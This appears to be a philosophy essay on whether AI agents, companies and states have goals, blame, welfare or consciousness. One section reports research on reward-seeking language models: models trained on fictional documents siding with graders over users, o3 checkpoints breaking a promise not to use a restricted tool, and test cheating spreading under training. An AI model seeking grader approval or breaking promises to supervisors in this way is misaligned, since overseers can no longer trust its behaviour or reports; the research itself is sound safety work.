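Many developers now build *agents* by running a model repeatedly and letting it use software, open files and keep notes. Goldstein and Levinstein think such systems provide striking new evidence about dispositions to act. A coding agent can divide a large task into smaller ones, write a list of steps, follow it across many files, run tests and change its approach when they fail. But Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications:

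- The agent's goals come from the user's instructions.
- Each session usually starts from nothing, so no lasting set of beliefs builds up.
- The agent's behaviour has several sources, including its early training, its later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, and there may be no settled ranking among them.

The first complication seems the least serious, because where a goal came from matters less than how the system behaves once it has the goal. An employee who adopts the boss's sales target is really trying to sell things. The second limits how long a goal can last, but even a goal that lasts only an afternoon counts as one, and developers can make it last longer by letting the agent keep notes.

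The third question is harder to answer. Suppose a travel agent of this kind has to find Omar the cheapest flight, its developer has told it to favour a partner airline, and its training rewarded quick answers. If it chooses the cheapest flight on some days and the partner airline on others, with no pattern, none of the three goals helps much in predicting what it will do. If it puts Omar's interests first every time, even when the search is slow, the attribution is sound.

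A notebook also changes which parts of the system adjust its behavior toward a goal, and so where to draw the boundary around what has the goal. Suppose the travel agent has written "Omar must reach Lisbon by Friday" in its notes, and it finds a train when a strike grounds the flights. If engineers replace the model with a rival company's, and the new model reads the notes and books the same train, the old network was not essential to the goal. If they instead delete the notes and the agent stops trying to get Omar to Lisbon, the notes were essential. With both results, the goal belongs to the combination of notes, tools and some sufficiently capable model.

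#### Objections to every candidate

Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argued in 2024 that language models are not agents. They follow the enactivist tradition, which ties agency to the organisation of living things. In their view, an agent must produce and maintain itself by its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be a lasting source of its interactions with its surroundings. They think language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. A model's weights stay the same whether its answer is good or bad, whereas a bacterium that swims away from sugar may die. They accept that a model can take part in purposeful tasks but deny that the purpose is the model's own.

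This view of agency is coherent, but it makes survival the main test of whether something has a goal. On this view, a bacterium has a goal but a chess program that adjusts to every defence does not. A company comes closer to meeting the conditions than a language model does, because it has to earn enough to pay its bills, and so would an agent that had to pay for its own computing time. Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions are therefore a weaker objection to the fourth candidate than to the network, and how much weaker depends on how developers build such agents.

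Keshet requires *commitment*. When a person promises something, they take the promise as their own, can tell whether they have kept it, and can answer for breaking it. Their intention means something to them, not only to an observer. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is faulty, not mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet considers language models to be like the thermometer in this respect. A model may write that people should keep their promises, write an excuse for breaking them in another context, and never try to reconcile the two.

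That example is good evidence that the network doesn't carry a commitment from one conversation to another. It doesn't show that, within a single conversation, the model can't stick to a position, object when the user misquotes it and correct itself. Keshet's main concern is moral responsibility, which may well require more than having a goal. For example, a dog that digs under a fence has the goal of getting out, though it has made no promises and can't justify its digging.

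### Siding with the grader

The best recent evidence of a goal nobody asked for concerns graders, the automatic processes that score a model's output. Graders usually reward what the developers intended, so a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves just like one trying to do what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two goals in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed.

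They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts about the preferences of graders, users and others, and trained copies of a model on them. In one set of documents, graders reward a compact way of writing lists in the programming language Python, called a comprehension, and users prefer ordinary loops. In another set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

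grader gap = R(graders prefer comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(graders prefer loops, users prefer comprehensions),

where R is the proportion of programs that use comprehensions. If a model writes comprehensions 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 points, and the model is siding with the grader. A negative gap would mean that it sides with users.

An observer who sees only a system's behaviour has to guess its beliefs and desires together. Here the researchers set the model's beliefs, so its choice is better evidence of its goals. They needed two parties with opposite preferences because an earlier version with only one party had failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and wrote comprehensions.

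To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For a version of the same model that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward, the average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

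They then applied the method to *checkpoints* of OpenAI's model o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. This training run rewarded ability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and European law, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

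One test involved honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. The researchers ran each version about 300 times and recorded how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
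| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint would look very honest to someone who tested it only under the second belief. But its honesty depended on what it believed would score well, and that dependence is much better evidence of a goal than a record of good or bad behaviour.

Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represents how easily it could cheat in a given environment, and that this representation becomes clearer during training. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and received less reward.

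But Højmark and colleagues claim only to measure a tendency on certain tasks, mostly coding, where training by reward is intense and the scoring is often obvious. The same model might ignore graders in ordinary chat. Their method also can't distinguish a model that wants a high score for its own sake from one that wants it in order to avoid further changes to itself. In their shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they add that cheating alone doesn't prove that a model is seeking reward. A model may have learned a narrow habit of skipping difficult tests without representing a grader.

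The trend may not be universal either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training by reward. The effect did not appear. This was one person's project during a course, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained by reward ends up like o3. Differences in the amount or variety of that training could explain the different result.

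#### Whose goal is it?

The tendency to side with the grader belongs to the network in one sense, because it is stored in the weights and shows up in hundreds of separate runs. But the network may not be pursuing a goal across those runs. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that different instances of a reward-seeking model generally don't share a goal, since each cares only about the reward for its own current actions. In the same way, 300 students can each want a good mark without any of them working to raise the total.

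An experiment could test whether a language model has a goal that spans conversations by offering one run a lower score in exchange for higher scores in ten others. A run whose only goal is its own reward should refuse. If it accepted, and other runs accepted the same trade, there would be a case for such a goal.

It is also unclear whether the goal belongs to the assistant character or to a player behind it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses the word "motivations" for high-level features that a network uses to simulate characters, which lie between the text it receives and the features that select its tokens. On this view, training by reward may make the assistant preoccupied with marks, just as it can make the assistant more polite. The preoccupation should fade when the network portrays a different speaker. If a pirate in a story also wrote whatever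 the grader was thought to like, that would be evidence of a player. The tests on o3 don't settle the question, because they were tasks for an assistant.

### Why reward-seeking can spread

Training by reward can make a trait more common even if no grader ever checks for it. Biologists describe how traits spread with the *Price equation*, and researchers have started to apply it to language models. It divides the change in the average level of a trait into two parts:

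change in average z = Cov(w, z) / (average w) + (average of w × Δz) / (average w).

Here z is the level of the trait, w is how successful its carrier is, and Δz is how much the trait changes as it passes from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if carriers with more of the trait tend to be more successful.

Suppose half of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. Of these, 60% are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. The average success rate is 0.5, and the covariance between reasoning about the grader and being correct is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the next generation of answers consists of copies of the correct ones, in the same proportions, and copying doesn't change whether an answer involves reasoning about the grader, the share that do rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10, from 50% to 60%. Money moves to accurate traders in a betting market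 by the same arithmetic. Real training shifts the share in the same direction, but in smaller steps.

The trait doesn't have to cause the success. If the model reasons about graders mostly on easy questions, the trait can still spread, unless the training compares answers only with other answers to the same question. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a model's internal features while the model learned to solve school mathematics problems. The grader checked only whether the answers were correct. The researchers measured the features in the twelfth layer and trained only later layers, so the feature levels for a given text could not change. A feature's average level could change only because the model began to write different texts, which removes the second part of the equation. Over 20 steps of training, the equation accurately accounted for how the features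 rose and fell.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, who developed it, hope that developers can use such measurements to find what makes unwanted traits spread and address the cause. One possible cause is variety in the training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that training by reward on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. In this model, reward-seeking dominates after training if the tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

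A simplified example shows why variety in training environments matters. Suppose a narrow habit, such as always running to the right, starts out a thousand times as common as reward-seeking. Both succeed equally often, and each training step doubles the weight of whatever succeeded. After 20 steps in a single environment, both weights have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still a thousand times as common. Now suppose each of the 20 steps takes place in a different environment with its own narrow habit. Each habit doubles once, but reward-seeking works everywhere and doubles 20 times. It gains on every habit by a factor of 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, and ends up roughly 500 times as common as any of them.

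The example assumes that a model that learns to seek reward in one environment will seek it in the others, and that narrow habits don't carry over at all. Neither assumption is exactly true of real models. A wish to do what the user intends would also work in many environments, and it would spread just as fast as reward-seeking wherever the grader rewarded what the user intended. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only where the grader rewards something else, such as code that passes the tests but doesn't do what the user asked.

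This kind of selection acts on the network, because the weights carry a disposition from one run to the next. It may still spread an aim that each run has only on its own behalf. Similarly, natural selection has given robins a strong tendency to feed their own chicks, although robins as a whole are not trying to feed the next generation of robins.

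## What having a goal does and does not imply about blame, interests and consciousness

A robin that kills a worm to feed its chicks has a goal, but nobody blames the robin for the worm's death. Most people do think a robin can suffer and that its life can go well or badly. People readily blame a company that knowingly sells contaminated milk, yet few think the company feels anything. So even if a goal clearly belongs to a whole group, we still have to ask separately whether the group can deserve blame, whether it has interests of its own and whether it is conscious.

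### What it takes to deserve blame

In their 2011 book, List and Pettit argue that an agent is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, adds that the agent's judgment of what is right must be able to guide what it does, which robins can't manage. Pettit, in *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do*, explains that this matters because when we blame someone, we assume that they share the values we are appealing to, would understand the charge, and could have acted differently.

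A company can meet all three conditions. Suppose the board of a ferry company reads that its ships sometimes leave port with their doors open. The directors discuss whether the risk to passengers is acceptable and decide not to pay for warning lights. The safer option was open to the company, it had a procedure for weighing that option, and the procedure produced the decision. List contrasts this control with a fluke, such as a muscle spasm in a person. The equivalent in a company might be a clerk mistyping a number and ordering the wrong part.

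A market fails the second condition, even if it has something like beliefs. Suppose a drought is coming and the price of grain rises until poor families can't afford bread. The price may reflect the coming scarcity, but nothing in the market represents the price as unfair, and even if something did, the price wouldn't fall as a result. A single trader may think it wrong to profit from hunger and sell cheaply, but the buyer can then resell the grain at the full price. Letting people bet on whether the price is fair wouldn't help, because somebody, perhaps an ethics committee, would have to decide which bets to pay, and the odds would only forecast that decision. The company that runs the grain exchange differs from the market because its board can consider whether to suspend trading.

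Some philosophers deny that even a company can deserve blame, and Fourie considers Manuel Velasquez's objection the strongest. He argues that a company's actions always originate in its members, and that only they literally have intentions, because intentions must exist in a conscious mind. A company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, on his view. (Moen's fictionalism also leaves the members as the only real agents.) List replies by comparing the members to a person's cerebellum, which helps to produce the person's movements, although the person is the one who acts. The person would still be the one who acts if a tiny agent inside the head did the cerebellum's job.

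The comparison supports List's claim that the group acts, but it doesn't excuse the members. If the tiny agent knew it was helping with a murder, we would blame it too. List accepts that individuals can be responsible for what they knowingly do in a group's name. He denies only that their responsibility always adds up to the group's.

### Harm without a culprit

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost 200 people died. An official inquiry found the operating company extremely careless about safety. Yet no individual bore legal responsibility to a degree that seemed to match the harm, and the company itself did not count in law as something that could be responsible. List, who takes the example from Pettit, calls such a shortfall a *responsibility gap*.

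Lütge and Mukerji, in *Responsibility, Order Ethics, and Group Agency*, describe a dilemma in which we either blame people for things they couldn't control or accept that in many cases nobody is responsible. List warns that it doesn't follow that the group is to blame. If an unforeseeable mix of crowds causes a stampede, and neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong, there may be no more blame to assign than after a landslide. We can blame a group only if it meets the conditions for blame.

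Dividing a group's responsibility among its members is also difficult. Suppose five directors vote four to one to cancel a ship's safety inspection. Each of the four can truthfully say that the ship would have sailed without an inspection even if their own vote had been different. Under a better test that List mentions, a person contributed to a result if their act was a necessary part of some set of acts that was enough to produce it. Any three votes to cancel were enough and two were not, so each of the four directors contributed.

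This test can identify contributors who did nothing wrong. In a version of the contract case that List discusses, the defendant is liable only if three points all hold, and each of the three judges rejects a different one. All three judges therefore think he isn't liable, but if they vote point by point, each point wins a majority and the court finds him liable. Every judge's votes were necessary for this verdict. But if each judge weighed the evidence carefully and answered honestly, none of them is at fault, even if the verdict is unjust.

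The court might not be at fault either. Suppose a clerk counts the votes, works out the verdict and sends it straight to the bailiffs. The court has no opportunity to judge the result, so it fails the second condition, and neither the court nor its members are responsible. If the court can instead reconsider a verdict that all its members reject, it can judge its options, and we can blame it for letting the verdict stand.

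Whoever designed the procedure may share the blame. List includes founders, policy makers and institutional designers among the people who may share responsibility for what a group does, along with the managers who act for it and the owners or regulators who authorise it. The designers of this court could have foreseen such a verdict and added a final review. But their responsibility is limited, because List and Pettit's theorem shows that no rule that meets its conditions can guarantee consistent judgements. We therefore can't blame designers just for choosing a rule that sometimes goes against its users. There also isn't always a designer to blame, since many of a market's customs grew up gradually and the people who wrote a court's rules may be long dead.

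List therefore suggests acting before any harm occurs. The law could require powerful organisations in high-stakes fields to show, before they get a licence, that they have the procedures a responsible agent needs. The ferry company would then either have been fit to take the blame or never have been allowed to run ferries. This wouldn't eliminate every gap, but it would make regulators partly responsible for organisations they license without checking.

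### Can things go well or badly for a group?

Theories of *welfare* try to explain what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. According to *hedonism*, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. On a *desire-based* account, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to write the novel and not just feel as if they had.

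If getting what you want can be good for you even when it doesn't change how you feel, perhaps something that has no feelings can also benefit from getting what it wants. A group with a goal could then be better or worse off depending on whether it achieves that goal.

However, a simple desire-based account counts too many things as good for a person. Derek Parfit imagined someone who meets a stranger with a serious illness, hopes that the stranger will recover, and never hears of them again. If the stranger recovers, the desire is fulfilled, but it is hard to believe that this improves the life of the person who had it. A common solution is to count only desires about one's own life.

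That solution gives odd results for groups, whose goals are often about other people. The American charity now called March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio, and turned to birth defects after vaccines brought polio under control in the United States. On the simple account, the vaccines were good for the charity because they achieved its goal, but on the restricted account they may have been bad for it because they left it with little to do. On either account, the charity's own gain or loss does not seem to have been a reason for or against vaccinating any child.

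On the view that welfare requires feeling, a desire matters to welfare only if the one who has it can be pleased or distressed by how things turn out. A charity can't be, although its staff can. If feeling weren't required, opening a window in January might harm a thermostat, and a tax that everyone welcomed might harm an economic model's representative consumer if the preferences assigned to it opposed the tax. A defender of the desire-based account of welfare can reply that thermostats and representative consumers don't have desires in the full sense. But this reply doesn't exclude companies, because a well-organised company has much richer goals than a thermostat.

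#### Responsibility without rights

List argues that a group can be responsible without having rights of its own. The argument depends on distinguishing *non-derivative* rights, which someone has because they matter in themselves, from *derivative* rights, which exist because they serve some other purpose. A doctor's professional powers are derivative, for example, because society grants them for the sake of patients. Companies and universities need derivative rights, such as the rights to own property, employ staff and make contracts, to do useful work.

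To decide who can have non-derivative rights, List compares several possible standards:

| Standard for mattering in itself | List's objection |
|---|---|
| Being human | Arbitrary, and it excludes all other animals |
| Having beliefs and goals and acting on them | Includes everything from British Petroleum to self-driving cars |
| Being able to make moral judgements and act on them | Includes some companies but excludes the great apes |
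| Having conscious experience, or the potential for it | None; List accepts this as a necessary condition |

If groups aren't conscious, they have only derivative rights. This matters for *Citizens United*, a 2010 case about political spending in which the United States Supreme Court extended certain free-speech rights to corporations. List thinks such rights can be justified only if they serve human beings, and whether they do in this case is at least debatable. The fact that a corporation is a person in law is not enough to justify them.

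One objection is that List chooses consciousness as the standard partly because it gives the expected answer that apes matter in themselves and oil companies don't. Someone with no opinion about oil companies might reasonably prefer the second standard, especially if they accepted a desire-based account of welfare. Still, consciousness has independent appeal, because pain seems to matter whatever kind of being feels it.

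List's position also raises a problem about punishing companies. If nothing can be bad for a company in itself, a fine can't make it suffer for what it did. This is mainly a problem for people who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, since a fine can still change what the company does and help compensate its victims. But the cost of the fine will fall on shareholders, staff and customers, who do have interests and may have done nothing wrong.

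### Is the United States conscious?

A being is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be that being, as there presumably is for a bat but not for a chair. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, contrasts this with *awareness*, which means having information and being able to use it. Groups can certainly have awareness. The FBI can be aware of a fact, and a university can sleep, in the sense that it closes for the vacation and responds only to emergencies. This doesn't show that groups have experiences. List cites research by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, who found people much less willing to attribute conscious feelings to groups than to attribute intentions to them.

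Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that reluctance to call a group conscious may be a prejudice. According to materialism, human beings are conscious because their matter is organised in the right way. Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens could be conscious even if they were physically very unlike us. Schwitzgebel thinks anyone who accepts both claims should probably accept that the United States is conscious too.

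The argument relies on two imaginary species. The first is a squid as intelligent as a human, with a brain spread over a thousand tentacles that communicate by light. It can detach the tentacles and send them across the sea while remaining a single thinker, so a conscious being doesn't have to be in one piece. The second looks like a woolly mammoth but has ten million insects in its head and hump instead of neurons. It appreciates Shakespeare, although none of the insects has heard of him. If this creature is conscious, a conscious being can be made of smaller animals.

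Schwitzgebel then compares the United States with a brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with around 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of what stimulates those cells counts as information from other people, the total is

3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ / 300 = 10¹⁴,

the same as in the brain. The fraction is only a guess, but Schwitzgebel points out that a mouse manages with fewer than 10⁸ neurons.

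A large quantity of information is not enough for consciousness, since a huge download wouldn't be conscious. Schwitzgebel adds that the United States uses information to pursue goals and monitor itself. For example, it watches for asteroids, counts its population and announces its positions to other countries. In his argument, having goals is part of the evidence for consciousness, though far from all of it.

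#### Conscious wholes with conscious parts

One could resist this conclusion by denying that a conscious being can have conscious parts. Schwitzgebel replies with an example from Ned Block. Suppose tiny conscious creatures entered your brain and did the work of your neurons. If a conscious being can't have conscious parts, you would lose consciousness, even though you would behave as before and go on describing your experiences.

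In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, Kammerer (2015) defends a narrower principle, which denies consciousness only to groups whose conscious members stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel objects that this principle seems ad hoc and may not exclude the groups that actually exist. The principle also makes a group's consciousness depend, strangely, on the internal workings of its members.

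David Chalmers suggested a different objection, without endorsing it. Perhaps the country's abilities come mostly from those of individual people and only slightly from the connections between them. If two people inside a mechanical mammoth controlled it by talking to each other, it would be natural to say that they were conscious and the mammoth was not. Schwitzgebel answers that a rabbit's visual system may also do most of the processing needed to spot a snake before it alerts the rest of the brain, and that millions of people exchange far more information than two.

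The evidence also differs. We would believe the mammoths were conscious largely because they talked about their experiences, and we believe rabbits are conscious largely because their brains resemble ours. The United States provides neither kind of evidence. When an official says the country is angry, we can explain the words by the anger of particular people and what they know about anger. Schwitzgebel also imagines squid-like animals only as clever as rabbits, but the reason to think those animals conscious is their resemblance to the squids that talk. The argument is therefore more convincing as a challenge to materialists to say what the country lacks, which is one way Schwitzgebel suggests taking it.

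#### How integrated is a group?

List takes up that challenge with *integrated information theory*, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. The theory holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts depend on one another. To measure this dependence, we imagine dividing the system into two parts, holding the first part's present state fixed and setting the second part's state at random. The more unpredictable this makes the first part's next state, the more the first part depends on the second. We then swap the two parts' roles, repeat the measurement and add the two results. Of all the possible divisions, we choose the one where this sum is lowest relative to the number of components in the smaller part. The system's integration, written Φ, is the sum for that division.

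Suppose 100 clerks sit in a circle, each holding up a black or a white card. Every minute, each clerk switches to the colour the neighbour on the left was showing. If we cut the circle into two halves of 50 and randomise one half, only one clerk in the other half becomes unpredictable, which adds one bit. Randomising the other half instead gives another bit, so the sum is 2 bits. No other division gives a lower sum relative to the size of its smaller part, so Φ is 2 bits. It would also be 2 bits with four clerks or a million. A large organisation can therefore have a very low Φ, even if everyone is connected to everyone else through some chain of colleagues.

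List gives three reasons to expect real groups to have a low Φ. First, companies and states consist of departments that mostly depend on their own members. Second, even within a governing board, if some members began to act at random, the rest would carry on in a fairly orderly way. Third, as Chalmers suggested, much of a group's thinking happens in individual members' heads. List concludes that a typical group's Φ is far below a mouse's, so there is close to nothing it is like to be a group agent.

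Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but doesn't seem to produce consciousness, and its parts are less integrated. When researchers stimulate the cortex of someone who is awake, the activity spreads in a complex pattern, but when the person is unconscious, the response stays local or becomes uniform.

But the theory remains very controversial, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a possible machine that would have a very high Φ while doing nothing but mechanical arithmetic. List can accept this example, because the argument requires only that a high Φ is necessary for much consciousness, not sufficient. The argument fails, though, if integration in this sense isn't necessary.

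*What it might be like to be a group agent* objects that List rejects group consciousness too quickly, because groups could in principle have the required integration. List agrees that a science-fiction group might, so the disagreement is partly about which groups we have in mind. No one has calculated Φ for an actual company. List's point about boards is also open to question, because directors may ignore a colleague who talks nonsense but listen carefully when they make sense. Randomising that colleague's behaviour would make the board look less integrated than it is in an ordinary meeting.

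Tononi's theory also has a stricter rule that only the most integrated level in a nested system is conscious. Since a person's brain is presumably more integrated than a company, the people would be conscious and the company would not. Schwitzgebel points out that, under this rule, one extra postal vote could make an election with enough voters and ballot measures more integrated than a human brain, and every voter would then lose consciousness without behaving any differently. List's main argument doesn't need this rule and is more plausible without it.

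Even if the United States were conscious, we might learn little from its goals about what it felt. Schwitzgebel notes that a country can't feel blood rushing to its head, and that we needn't claim to know what it is like, if anything, for it to enforce an embargo. A successful embargo might please the country, distress it or leave it feeling nothing in particular, so we wouldn't know whether achieving its goal was good for it.
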